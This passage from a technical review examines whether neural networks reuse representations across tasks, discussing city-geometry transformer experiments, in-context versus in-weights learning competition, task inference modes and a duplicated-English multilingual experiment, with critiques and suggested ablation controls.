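A simpler explanation is that the measurement, as the paper defines it, covers the activations that all three output layers share. The three-task model has to prepare the answer to addition for every input, so a change to its weights will disturb addition's features whether or not x² + y² uses them. The plots also come from a single seed. For the model trained on x² + y² alone, combinations of additive and multiplicative features explained at most 16% of the variation.

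### Tests that would separate overlap from reuse

The most direct test is to ablate addition's main frequencies in a joint model and measure performance on every task. An experimenter could fit the part of the shared activations that varies as cos(ω(x + y)) and sin(ω(x + y)) at those frequencies, and subtract only that part before the last MLP block. Addition should fail. If x² + y² fails too, it probably reuses the same quantity. The experimenter could then remove everything in the activation directions that contained this part. If multiplication still works after the first ablation but fails after the second, it overlaps with addition in those directions without using the same quantity. If it works after both, the two tasks are separate at that point in the network. Each ablation needs a comparison with ablating random directions that carry a similar amount of variance.

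A list of the frequencies a model uses has to be fairly complete to explain its performance. Furuta and colleagues filtered the logits of single-task models to keep only the main frequencies. An addition model still worked, but a subtraction model's loss rose from almost zero to 0.71, so the subtraction model also relied on weaker frequencies.

Nguyen's neuron measurements would be easy to add. In a joint model, one could check whether the neurons tuned to a frequency of x + y are also tuned to a frequency of the summed logarithms, then ablate the neurons tuned to both. If this damaged both tasks, it would show that they depend on the same neurons. Patching would still be needed to test whether those neurons add angles for each task.

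Xu proposes training x² + y² with only addition, only multiplication, or both, to find out what each contributes. Repeating this over many seeds would help because the main frequencies vary between seeds. If x² + y² adopts whichever frequency addition uses, and only when addition is in the mixture, the case that addition influences it would be much stronger. Ablations would still have to show that x² + y² depends on that frequency.

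## Seven geometry tasks about the same cities

In Park's geometry experiments, from February 2026, every task is a question about the same cities, and the coordinates of those cities are enough to answer all of them. This makes it much easier to say in advance what the tasks could share than when one transformer learns both addition and x² + y².

### A map the model never sees

The world consists of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Park multiplies their longitudes and latitudes by ten and treats the results as points on a flat plane. Each city also gets a random number between 0 and 9999 as its name. The model sees only these names and the answers to questions such as

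dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769

cross(c_2345,c_6789;c_0123,c_4567)=TRUE

The first line gives the distance between two cities, in tenths of a degree. The second means that the segment between the first two cities crosses the segment between the other two. The model reads and writes one character at a time, so a city's name takes several tokens.

| Task | Answer | Arrangement of the cities after training on this task alone |
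|---|---|---|
| Distance | distance between two cities | thin threads |
| Angle | angle formed by three cities | a two-dimensional sheet |
| Triangle area | area between three cities | arcs |
| Perimeter | length of the outline of several cities | often a sheet |
| Compass | one of eight directions | separate clusters |
| Inside | whether a city lies within the outline of others | a diffuse cloud |
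| Crossing | whether two lines cross | none, because training fails |

The cities' coordinates never appear in the training data. Memorising answers would help the model only a little, since the distance task has only one million training examples for almost 13 million pairs of cities. But a model that learns where the cities are can use their locations for every task.

Because the coordinates are separate from the tasks, Park can compare models that learned about the same cities from tasks with nothing else in common. Park can also add a city and calculate the correct answer to every question about it without changing any old answers. This isn't possible in arithmetic modulo 97, where a 98th number would change the modulus and many of the existing sums.

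### One task at a time

Park first trained a separate six-layer transformer with vectors of width 128 on each task and examined the activations after the fifth layer. The arrangements in the table varied somewhat between seeds, but each task's type remained recognisable.

By the end of training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates with an R² close to 1 for every task except crossing. Even so, CKA was as low as 0.48 between models trained on different tasks.

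Models trained on distance were the least similar to the rest, which is hard to explain from how the task is defined. A perimeter is a sum of distances, yet models trained on perimeters arranged the cities more like models trained on angles than like those trained on distance.

The arrangements also formed early. After about the first 15% of training they hardly changed, although the loss kept falling and accuracy kept rising.

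### Joint training makes the maps more alike

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that neural networks become more alike as they grow because they all come to represent the same reality. One mechanism it suggests is the multitask scaling hypothesis, which holds that models that learn more tasks should end up with more similar representations because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.

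For example, a model that learns only triangle areas could use a map stretched to twice its width and squashed to half its height, since this leaves every area unchanged. If the cities were spread equally in both directions, the CKA between this map and the true one would be about 0.75. The distorted map gives wrong distances, so fewer maps would work for a model that also learns distances. That model could still correct the distortion in later layers, so the hypothesis describes a tendency rather than a strict rule.

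Park tested the hypothesis by training models on two or three tasks at once, then comparing models that had no task in common. Their average CKA levelled off at about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6, with little difference between two tasks and three, but was still rising in layer 3. Two models trained on the same pair of tasks from different seeds scored at least 0.89, so switching to entirely different tasks lowered the similarity only modestly. When Park trained a model on all seven tasks and plotted its main directions of variation, the plot looked like a world map, without the use of a probe.

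This is good evidence that joint training makes the representations of the cities more alike. The single-task models had also learned their tasks well (apart from crossing, which Park left out of the average), so unfinished learning doesn't explain the difference. Longer training doesn't explain it either, because every run processed 42 million examples. Park attributes the convergence to the variety of tasks, but the two-task models also saw two million different examples, while the single-task models saw only one million, repeated twice as often. Training single-task models on two million different examples could rule out the variety of examples as the cause.

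What converges is less clear. *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, a companion paper, reports that all the models contain a linear map of the world and that joint training enlarges it until it dominates the main directions of variation. Since CKA gives most weight to those directions, it would rise even if nothing else in the models became more alike. Suppose two models share a two-dimensional map, and each has ten other directions unrelated to those in the other model. If each map direction has twice the variance of each unrelated direction, CKA is 8/18, or 0.44. At five times the variance, it is 50/60, or 0.83. The example is invented, but these two CKA values span most of the range that Park measured. Removing the map from both models and comparing what is left would show whether anything else converges.

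Chance agreement is a smaller concern for Park's models than for comparisons across model sizes. His models all have the same width, and he compared them on the same cities. Unrelated random activations of that size would have a CKA of only about 0.05. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the tendency of larger models to have higher CKA largely disappeared when *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrected for chance, though larger models still agreed more on which inputs are close neighbours.

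Park calls his evidence for the hypothesis partial because he tested only one architecture. His cities are also a favourable case, since two numbers per city are enough for every task and so provide an obvious representation to converge on. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, by Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, gives theoretical support for an idealised version of this convergence. It shows that agents that optimally solve many classification tasks about the same world come to represent its underlying variables along roughly perpendicular directions. The result assumes optimal performance, so it doesn't explain how a transformer would learn such a representation through ordinary training.

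Similar representations also don't prove that the tasks use what the models have in common. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that the representations shared by 16 language models contained information relevant to reasoning problems, but the models didn't use that information. A better test of reuse in the city models would be to move one city's activation along the map and see whether its distances, angles and compass directions all change to match the new position.

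### The task that needed a partner

When crossing was trained alone, accuracy stayed near chance and the probe never found the coordinates. Crossing trained successfully when paired with any other task.

Park speculates that the partner task builds a map of the cities, which crossing can then use. This would resemble the arithmetic experiments of Both and colleagues, in which early training on MAX and MED allowed a small model to learn addition. Park's explanation is plausible but untested. The partner task might just help training get past a plateau, whether or not crossing uses its map. The yes-or-no answer can't fully explain crossing's difficulty, because the inside task also has a yes-or-no answer and trains well alone.

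A useful control would be to pair the crossing task with distances from a shuffled map, in which each city has another city's coordinates. If the model still learned the crossing task, a shared map couldn't be the reason.

### A hundred new cities

Park then tested whether the seven-task model could learn new cities. He placed 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and called them Atlantis. He then fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on new data. Each run used 100,000 examples of one task, all involving at least one Atlantis city. He added 20,000 of the original examples to limit forgetting, plus a few hundred examples of every task with no Atlantis cities.

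If all seven tasks read a city's position from one map, it should be enough to learn the new positions from any of them. Park measured the improvement on each task on a scale where 0 means no better than before fine-tuning and 1 means as good as on ordinary cities. For tasks with numerical answers,

improvement = log(e₀ / e) / log(e₀ / e₁)

where e₀ and e are the errors on Atlantis before and after fine-tuning, and e₁ is the error on ordinary cities. If the error falls from 1,000 to 100 and the error on ordinary cities is 10, the improvement is 0.5.

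After fine-tuning on angles, the model could use the new cities much better in all the other tasks too, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances. Tasks that helped the model use the new cities in other tasks also tended to gain little from fine-tuning on those other tasks, though this pattern was noisy.

The CKA between single-task models partly predicted these results. Fine-tuning on task X tended to help more with task Y when the CKA between a model trained only on X and one trained only on Y was higher. This is surprising, because the fine-tuned model had learned all seven tasks together and seemed to have one map for all of them. This is a correlation, and Park doesn't claim that raising the CKA would improve the transfer.

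He calls a task divergent if models trained on it alone have low CKA with models trained on the other tasks. Distance is the only such task in these experiments, so we can't tell whether its low similarity or something else about it matters.

Park also fine-tuned the model on all 21 pairs of tasks. He expected each pair to do as well on any given task as the better of its two members:

improvement from A and B together = max(improvement from A, improvement from B)

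The pairs that fell clearly below this all included distance, so adding distance examples undid some of the benefit of the other task. The other task still had its full 100,000 examples, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the harm. Too little capacity doesn't seem to explain it either, because a model with about four times as many parameters showed the same pattern.

To find out where the model had placed the new cities, Park trained a probe on 4,000 ordinary cities and applied it to Atlantis. After fine-tuning on angle and compass, the probe placed the new cities fairly close to their true positions. After distance and perimeter, it failed completely. Across all the task pairs, errors were nearly ten times as large when the pair included distance. A model that had seen Atlantis from the start of training represented it like any other place, so its location in the middle of an ocean wasn't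 the problem. In a plain-language summary, Park writes that the model puts the new cities in a "disconnected corner".

Park suggests that training on distances changes "hidden spaces", directions in the activations that the distance task uses but that PCA and probes don't reveal. The model could then get distances to the new cities right even though they aren't on the common map. This fits the probe results, but Park acknowledges that he hasn't identified the mechanism. One could test the explanation by fine-tuning the model on distances and then ablating the directions outside the map. If the explanation is right, the model should get distances to Atlantis wrong but still use the map for ordinary cities.

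The seven tasks may well use the same map for the original cities. But during fine-tuning on distances, any change to the weights that produces correct distances will lower the loss, whether or not it puts the new city on the map. Park describes this as a difference between the forward pass, which computes an answer, and the backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. Ablation and patching on the finished model can show that two tasks share a representation, but not that further training on one task will update it for both.

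### Good maps and bad maps from the same training

Chance also affects how well a shared map supports later learning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 models on all seven tasks, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model on an eighth task, the signed angle between two line segments. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all outside them, while the test mixed cities from both groups.

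The models' losses before fine-tuning were within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Of the 278 models, 216 scored at or below 20.5%, the level that Yang and Park treat as no real generalisation. Yet the median model got 89% of new questions right when all the cities came from the same group. Learning seven tasks about the same cities therefore didn't reliably produce a map that an eighth task could use.

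Yang and Park tested whether the map was responsible by adding each city's true coordinates to the activations throughout training. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%, while shuffled coordinates made no difference. They also trained two poor models to match the layer-5 activations of a good one, and continued this matching during fine-tuning. This raised accuracy on mixed questions to 28% and 27%, while matching the good model's outputs instead left it at about 7%. The activations clearly matter, but Yang and Park couldn't identify which property makes one map better than another, and simple measures of a map's geometry barely predicted the result.

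Learning the same tasks isn't enough to create one map. In another experiment, Yang and Park trained models on all seven tasks but left out every question that mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere. These models formed two separate maps. Further training on the mixed questions, for all seven tasks, blurred the maps into each other without joining them. Accuracy on mixed questions in the eighth task was only 11%, and none of the 25 runs passed the 20.5% threshold. Matching the activations of a model trained on mixed questions raised accuracy well above chance. These networks could therefore hold a single map, but ordinary fine-tuning didn't produce one.

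Yang and Park repeated the matching experiment with Pythia-160M, a small language model with ten public versions trained from different seeds. They fine-tuned the weakest version on facts about invented people and tested it on questions that combine two facts. Matching a deep layer of a stronger version raised accuracy to 40%, compared with 26% when they kept the model close to its own earlier activations. Matching an early layer gave no such benefit.

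### More tasks, or the right one

Two numbers are rarely enough for every task. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used whole numbers and permutations instead, training four-layer transformers on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks. The whole-number tasks included addition and finding greatest common divisors, while the permutation tasks required the model to report properties such as how many items stay in their original place.

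Linear probes predicted the answers to tasks left out of training more accurately when the transformer had trained on more tasks. For whole numbers, R² rose from 0.20 after one task to 0.37 after sixteen. For permutations, it rose from 0.21 after one task to 0.31 after eight and was 0.30 after sixteen. A probe on an untrained transformer scored 0.215 for permutations, so training on one task did not improve the score there.

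The representations of permutations were far less alike than those of the cities. The average CKA was 0.09 between models trained on single, unrelated properties, and 0.29 between models trained on four properties each, when no property in one set was directly related to any in the other. Meng and colleagues don't compare these figures, which come from separate experiments, but the increase agrees with Park's result. The lower similarity suggests that Park's 0.85 depends on how well a single map serves all seven tasks.

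Comparing two permutation models on identical inputs can miss similar computations. A descent is a place where the next item in a permutation is smaller, and a recoil is a descent in the inverse permutation. When Meng and colleagues gave a permutation to a model trained on descents and its inverse to a model trained on recoils, CKA was higher than when both models received the same permutation. They found the same for all eight pairs of properties related in this way.

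They also tested how quickly the whole-number models learned a new task, predecessor (n − 1), from just 20 examples:

| Earlier training | Accuracy on predecessor |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 4 tasks | 0.3% |
| 8 tasks, including successor (n + 1) | 72% |
| The same tasks without successor | 17% |
| 16 tasks | 21% |
| 16 tasks, trained for twice as long | 36% |

Successor evidently matters a lot. Leaving it out gave the other seven tasks slightly more training, so too little practice on them can't explain the drop.

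The last row is the control for equal exposure. All the other trained models had 20,000 updates, so the model with sixteen tasks saw half as many examples of each task as the model with eight. Doubling its updates made the exposure equal but closed only about 30% of the gap in accuracy. Competition between the tasks may explain the rest, although there were only three seeds and their results varied widely. Transfer to the other new tasks was weak even after training on eight tasks: 8% on modular addition, 1% on least common multiples and zero on sorting.

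Accuracy on ordinary addition also fell, from 86% with eight tasks to 35% with sixteen. Competition between tasks could explain the drop, but so could less training on addition, which had half as many examples in the larger mixture. Meng and colleagues used their equal-exposure control only for predecessor. Measuring addition in the model trained for twice as long would help separate the two explanations.

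## Two strategies competing within one task

Two ways of solving a single task can compete inside a network much as two tasks can. Suppose a transformer must label a handwritten character, and its input contains another drawing of that character with the label attached. The transformer can copy the label from the input, which is a form of in-context learning (using information in the input without changing the weights). If the character had the same label throughout training, the transformer can also recall the label from its weights, which is in-weights learning.

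Singh and colleagues (2023) found that in-context learning can appear early in training and later disappear. Competition from recall could explain why it disappears, but not why it appears. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation in a transformer small enough to examine part by part. It has two layers with eight attention heads each, vectors of width 64 and no MLP blocks.

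### One training sequence and four tests

The training set has 12,800 characters, counting rotated and mirrored versions separately, with 20 drawings of each. A pretrained image network turns each drawing into a vector. Each sequence has two labelled drawings and a final drawing whose label the transformer must give. One of the labelled drawings always shows the same character as the final one, and each character keeps its label throughout training, so the transformer can either copy the label from the sequence or recall it from training.

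In the table, A₁ and A₂ are two drawings of character A. The training labels of A, B and C are 11, 12 and 13.

| Sequence | Labelled drawings | Final drawing | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A₁ = 11, B₁ = 12 | A₂ | 11, by either strategy |
| In-context test | A₁ = 0, B₁ = 1 | A₂ | 0, by copying only |
| In-weights test | B₁ = 12, C₁ = 13 | A₂ | 11, by recall with no help from the input |
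| Mixed test | B₁ = 11, C₁ = 13 | A₂ | 11, by recall with the right label in view |
| Flip test | A₁ = 12, B₁ = 11 | A₂ | 12 by copying, 11 by recall |

For every test except the in-weights one, Singh and colleagues compare only the scores of the two labels in the input, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

The trained transformer did poorly on the in-weights test, as similar models had in the 2023 study. After a very long run, it got only 0.08% right, compared with 0.008% for guessing among all 12,800 labels. Yet it got 98.7% right on the mixed test. The transformer has learned which label belongs to which character, but it can use this knowledge only to choose between labels in its context. Singh and colleagues call this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning, shortened here to constrained recall.

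The transformer learns to use the context first. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, it does better than chance on both the in-context test and the mixed test, so both strategies are present. The flip test shows which strategy determines the answer when they disagree. Early in this period, the transformer mostly copies the label from the context. Later, the two strategies are about equally strong. By the end, the transformer always gives the label from training, and its score on the in-context test has fallen back. Changing the random starting weights changes the timing of these stages but not their order.

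The two strategies always agree on the training sequences, so the loss never penalises one for contradicting the other. Whatever makes them compete must therefore be further inside the network.

### Two circuits with the same second layer

The input is five tokens long: a drawing, its label, another drawing, its label and the final drawing. In-context learning works in three steps, using what researchers call an induction circuit:

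1. At each label, a first-layer head attends to the previous token, which is the drawing, and adds information about it to the label's position.
2. At the final drawing, a second-layer head compares that drawing with the information at the two label positions and attends to the better match.
3. The second-layer head copies the label it attends to, and this becomes the answer.

Constrained recall differs only in the first step. At each label, the first-layer head attends to the label itself. Singh and colleagues believe the head turns the label into something like a typical drawing of the character that had this label in training. They couldn't verify this directly, but it would explain why the second layer can keep working as before.

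In the flip test, A₁ has the label 12 and B₁ has the label 11, the reverse of their labels in training. If the first-layer heads attend to the previous token, the position of the 12 holds information about A. The second layer matches this information with A₂ and outputs 12. If the first-layer heads attend to the labels themselves, the position of the 12 holds information about B, and the position of the 11 holds information about A. The second layer again matches A₂ with the information about A, but now outputs 11.

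Singh and colleagues used ablation to find out how much the second layer depends on the first at the end of training. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a query vector from the current position with key vectors from the positions it could read. It then copies value vectors from the positions it chose. The team removed the first layer's contribution to one of these at a time and measured accuracy on the mixed test:

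| First-layer output removed from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| nothing | 98.7% |
| the final output only | 98.5% |
| second-layer queries | 95.4% |
| second-layer values | 59.3% |
| second-layer keys | 57.5% |

If the first layer stops contributing to either the keys or the values, the transformer does little better than guessing. The second layer therefore depends on the first both to find the right label and to copy it. The first layer has almost no direct effect on the answer.

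This is odd because a one-layer transformer learns constrained recall just as well. The two-layer model learns a more complex circuit than the task requires, one that is almost the same as the circuit for in-context learning.

The second layer also has to fit 12,800 associations between characters and labels into eight heads, each with only eight dimensions. The heads look alike on average but behave differently on individual sequences. When Singh and colleagues made one head attend more sharply, accuracy improved if that head was the only active one in its layer, but often fell if all the heads were active. They suggest that the heads store the associations in superposition, but call this evidence preliminary.

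### Swapping layers between checkpoints

Similar attention patterns don't prove that the two strategies use the same second layer. A stronger test combines layers from different points in a single training run.

Singh and colleagues took the second layer and the output layer from the end of training, when the transformer relied on constrained recall, and put them into every earlier checkpoint. Hybrids made from checkpoints after the first flat stretch of training behaved almost exactly like the originals, with in-context learning rising and falling at the usual times. A second layer from a transformer that no longer learns in context can therefore still do its part of in-context learning if it is paired with an early first layer.

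In the reverse experiment, they fixed the embeddings and first layer at one checkpoint and took the rest of the model from later ones. The model still behaved as it had at the earlier checkpoint, so the change of strategy comes from the first layer.

This is among the best evidence of reuse in these experiments. The swaps show that one set of second-layer weights works for both strategies, and the keys and values show what those weights do for them. Ablation would show only that both strategies depend on the second layer. Singh and colleagues also retrained nothing, whereas Furuta and colleagues had to retrain the remaining parts when they moved weights between addition and multiplication models.

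### How constrained recall helps in-context learning appear

Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning was harder to learn as the only possible strategy than as one of two. When they assigned new labels to the characters in every sequence, so there was nothing to recall, training from scratch got stuck on a long plateau. This suggests that in-context learning does not appear early simply because it is the easier strategy.

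Copying in the second layer and the output layer from the end of the ordinary run, and keeping them frozen, removed the plateau. Only the embeddings and the first layer then had to be learned, and in-context learning appeared quickly. This suggests that a transformer trained from scratch on the relabelled data learns slowly because both layers have to become useful at the same time.

However, the supplied weights came from a run that had gone through a period of in-context learning, which might have shaped them. For a stricter test, Singh and colleagues trained another transformer only on sequences like those in the mixed test, which copying can't solve, and supplied second layers from different points in this run. Layers from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences allowed in-context learning to develop, although it had never appeared in the run itself, while earlier and later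 layers didn't. The early failures show that freezing just any second layer isn't enough. The late failures probably occurred because the second layer had become too specialised in recall.

Constrained recall can also prevent in-context learning. When Singh and colleagues switched this second transformer to ordinary training data, in-context learning appeared for a while if the switch came early, but never appeared if constrained recall had already formed. This may explain an earlier finding that in-context learning fails to emerge when the training data has few characters and few drawings of each. Recall is easy to learn from such data, so it may develop before in-context learning does.

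Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from game theory. The strategies cooperate in the second layer, because training for constrained recall produces weights that in-context learning can use. They compete in the first layer, where a head that attends more to a label must attend less to the drawing before it.

Constrained recall seems to help in-context learning, but not the other way around. When Singh and colleagues prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, in-context learning never appeared, but constrained recall developed on almost the same schedule. The transformer therefore does not have to learn in context before it can develop constrained recall. In-context learning also does not depend on a few heads that happened to start out in a helpful state. It relied on three first-layer heads in the main run,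 but when the team disabled them and retrained from the same starting weights, it still appeared, only slightly later.

The experiments explain less well why the model can't use some first-layer heads to attend to drawings and others to attend to labels. The layer has eight heads, and three were enough for in-context learning. Training models with more first-layer heads would show whether the competition comes from a shortage of heads. If it does, adding heads should make in-context learning last longer or survive alongside constrained recall.

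### A mathematical model with four vectors

Singh and colleagues reduced their explanation to a problem in which gradient descent learns four vectors, a, b, c and d. The vector a represents the first layer's part in in-context learning, and d its part in constrained recall. Both strategies need b and c, which represent the second layer. The loss is

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

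The starred vectors are the targets. The product a⊗b⊗c is a table of every product of one entry from a, one from b and one from c, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of a table's entries. The whole product is close to zero if any of the three vectors is, so it represents a circuit that works only when all its parts do.

The first bracket measures how far in-context learning is from complete, and the second factor does the same for constrained recall. Because the loss multiplies them, perfecting either strategy removes most of the loss. The constant μ makes in-context learning slightly worse in the long run, since the first bracket cannot fall below μ. The last term raises the loss when a and d are both large, which represents the competition in the first layer. In the main simulations, μ and α are both 0.1. The vector d has 160 entries and the others have 20, which makes constrained recall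 slower to learn.

A smaller version shows why in-context learning fades. (This simplification is not in the paper.) Suppose training has already found b and c, and replace a and d with single numbers whose targets are 1:

L = ((1 − a)² + 0.1)(1 − d)² + 0.1a²d²

When in-context learning is complete and constrained recall hasn't started, a = 1 and d = 0, and the loss is 0.1. Increasing d lowers the loss because of the 0.1 in the first bracket. But as d grows, the last term adds more to the loss when a is large. The loss is lowest at a = 0.91 when d = 0.5, and at a = 0.11 when d = 0.9. Gradient descent ends at a = 0 and d = 1, where the loss is zero.

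Both constants must be nonzero for this to happen. If μ is zero, the loss is already zero at a = 1 and d = 0, so nothing changes and in-context learning persists. If α is zero, d still grows to 1, but nothing reduces a, and the network keeps both strategies.

The full model produces the same rise and fall. Across 12 random seeds the timing varied, and in some runs the vectors never left the initial plateau. Singh and colleagues chose the competition term and the long-run disadvantage of in-context learning to fit what they had seen, so reproducing the fading is weak evidence for the simulation. The simulation also produces a more convincing result that they hadn't planned, in which constrained recall briefly gets worse just as in-context learning is nearly complete. When they rechecked the transformer's loss on the mixed test, they found a similar setback they had overlooked. They don't fully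 understand its cause.

### Making in-context learning last

The model also suggests that removing in-context learning's long-run disadvantage would keep it from fading. Singh and colleagues reasoned that copying is at a disadvantage because the two drawings of a character usually differ. To copy, the transformer has to recognise that A₁ and A₂ show the same character, and A₁ changes from one sequence to the next, whereas for constrained recall it compares A₂ with a label that never changes.

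They therefore changed the training data so that the matching drawing in the input was identical to the final one. Each character still had 20 drawings, so recall was as hard as before. In-context learning now appeared and stayed, and by the end of training the transformer copied in almost every flip test.

The change had a similar effect in a larger transformer with 12 layers and MLP blocks, trained on sequences with eight labelled drawings, three of them identical to the final drawing. In-context learning showed no sign of declining. This result is less conclusive because in-context learning fades much more slowly in the larger transformer and hadn't completely disappeared with ordinary data either.

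The persistent strategy may also be narrower than the original one, because a transformer can find an identical drawing without knowing which drawings show the same character. Testing the new transformer on sequences with two different drawings of a character would show how much of the original ability it has.

*Contrast Matters* (2026) found a loosely similar pattern in models fine-tuned with examples in their input. When the examples were chosen at random, the models' ability to learn from them declined steadily during training. When the examples were similar to the question, the models relied least on their weights but were also more likely to copy labels blindly.

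### How general is the explanation?

Two-layer transformers showed in-context learning with one common way of encoding token positions but not with two others, perhaps because those two make it hard for first-layer heads to attend to the previous token. Adding MLP blocks didn't change the main result. But with only five drawings per character, in-context learning faded and then came back, so it is hard to be sure that any strategy is final.

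*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same rise and fall of in-context learning in a one-layer transformer, which never forms an induction circuit. The switch in the first layer therefore explains how one network changed its strategy, but the general cause can't depend on having two layers.

The strategy that takes over can also differ. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeated the experiment on the same collection of characters, again with fixed labels, and found that in-context learning declined as pure in-weights learning improved. It also found that transformers that applied the same layers repeatedly, or gained layers during training, relied more on in-context learning than ordinary transformers of the same depth. Repeating layers sometimes weakened recall.

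### More tasks, or less data for each

The number of tasks can also seem to determine which strategy a transformer uses. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences that each come from a hidden task. In the simplest version, a task is a biased die and the transformer predicts the next roll. In another, a task is a Markov chain, a table of probabilities for which of six symbols comes next given the current one.

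The transformer can again use two strategies. One is retrieval, where it identifies which training task the sequence comes from and predicts accordingly. The other is extrapolation, where it estimates the probabilities from the sequence itself, for instance by counting how often each number has come up. Only extrapolation works well on a die that was not in the training data.

Three main tasks supplied 90% of the training sequences, and a varying number of minor tasks shared the other 10%. Yan and colleagues calculated the ideal predictions for each strategy and measured how far the transformer's predictions were from both, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

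score = log(KL from retrieval / KL from extrapolation)

A negative score means the transformer is closer to retrieval. The score became positive when there were more minor tasks, perhaps because having many tasks forced the transformer to learn a general method.

But when 10% of the data is divided among more tasks, each one gets less. To separate the two effects, Yan and colleagues trained the Markov-chain models again and increased the total share of the minor tasks in proportion to their number, so that each kept the same amount of data. The two designs are identical at 64 minor tasks:

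| Minor tasks | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor tasks share 10% of the data | −4.15 | −2.99 | −1.45 | +0.90 | +2.99 |
| Data per minor task held fixed | −1.28 | −1.63 | −1.45 | −0.56 | not possible |

When the data per task was held fixed, the transformer still used retrieval at 256 tasks. Yan and colleagues conclude that the shrinking data per task, not the number of tasks itself, caused the switch. The controls described at the beginning are meant to catch this kind of mistake about the cause.

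The first part of this conclusion is well supported, since the extra data reversed the result at 256 tasks. The second part is too strong. At 1,024 tasks, keeping the fixed amount per task would have required giving the minor tasks 160% of the data, so Yan and colleagues gave them 80%, or half that amount per task. The transformer switched to extrapolation, with a score of +1.75. In the original design, 128 minor tasks each get this same half amount, and the transformer is only just about to switch. The number of tasks may therefore matter, though the main tasks' share of the data also fell from 90% to 20% between these two runs.

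Wider networks also switched at a larger number of minor tasks. In the original design, a transformer of width 32 switched at about 32 minor tasks, one of width 128 at about 150, and one of width 512 at about 390. This would be expected if remembering individual tasks takes up capacity, since a wider network can remember more of them before extrapolation becomes the better strategy. But networks of every width still switched within the range tested, and increasing the width from 256 to 512 made little difference.

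These two strategies coexist in the trained network, unlike those that Singh and colleagues studied, and they use nearly perpendicular directions of its activations. Random directions would also be nearly perpendicular, so Yan and colleagues followed the directions through training. The activations for unfamiliar tasks began largely within the directions used for retrieval and moved out of them as extrapolation developed, so training did separate the two strategies.

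Ablations support the view that the two strategies use separate directions in the middle layers. In the Markov-chain models, removing the retrieval directions from these layers eliminated all the benefit of context on the main tasks but only 13% of it on unfamiliar ones. Removing a second set of directions eliminated 2% of the benefit on the main tasks and almost 100% on unfamiliar ones. Yan and colleagues had found this second set by optimisation on minor-task data, so some damage to unfamiliar tasks was to be expected, and the small loss on the main tasks is more informative. Both strategies might still use the same heads and MLP blocks, which these ablations don't test. The strategies are no longer separate in the last layers, where the activations mostly encode the next prediction, whichever strategy produced it.

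## Copied languages and future tokens: experiments repeated on natural language

Results from tasks that experimenters design may not hold for ordinary text. Two studies tested this by running a controlled experiment and then a similar one on natural language. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained one model on two languages. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked whether a model's activations at one position in a text help predict only the next token or also later ones.

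### English in two sets of symbols

Schäfer and colleagues copied English by duplicating its vocabulary of 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words). If "cat" is token 512, its twin in the copy might be token 16,512. Each training sequence uses one version, chosen at random. Grammar, meaning and word frequencies stay the same, so the two tasks differ only in their symbols. The control suggested earlier for Xu's arithmetic models, addition under two sets of names, uses the same idea.

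The main transformer has 12 layers, vectors of width 768 and 85 million parameters excluding embeddings, and it trains on 1.2 billion tokens of English books. The score is perplexity, e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 22 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 22 equally likely tokens.

To measure transfer, Schäfer and colleagues also trained single-language models on different amounts of text and fitted a curve to their perplexities. They then calculated

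token efficiency = (tokens a single-language model needs to reach the same perplexity) / (tokens the joint model saw in that language)

A value above 1 means that the other language helped, and a value below 1 means that it hurt. If the model treated the copies as one language, every token would count for both, and the efficiency would reach its ceiling, which is 2 for an even mix of two languages. The last column of the table gives the ceiling for each mix (a calculation not in the paper).

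| Training mix | Perplexity, language 1 | Perplexity, language 2 | Token efficiency, language 2 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two languages, 50% each | 26.1 | 26.1 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Two languages, 90% and 10% | 22.5 | 32.8 | 2.08 | 10 |
| Ten languages, 10% each | 35.5 | 35.7 | 1.67 | 10 |
| Ten languages, one with 50% and nine with 5.6% | 24.6 | 33.4 | 3.56 | 18 |

With the even split, the joint model reached a perplexity of 26.1, surprisingly worse than the 25.3 of a model trained on just one language with half the text and half the updates. Learning both languages made the model slightly worse at each, even though the two tasks are about as alike as tasks can be. A network could handle both copies by giving twin tokens the same embedding and reusing everything between the embeddings and the output layer.

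The benefit from an unequal mix is also surprising, because developers of multilingual models often show rare languages more often than they occur, assuming that more balance gives better results. In the 90/10 mix, the rare copy did about as well as a single-language model with twice as much text.

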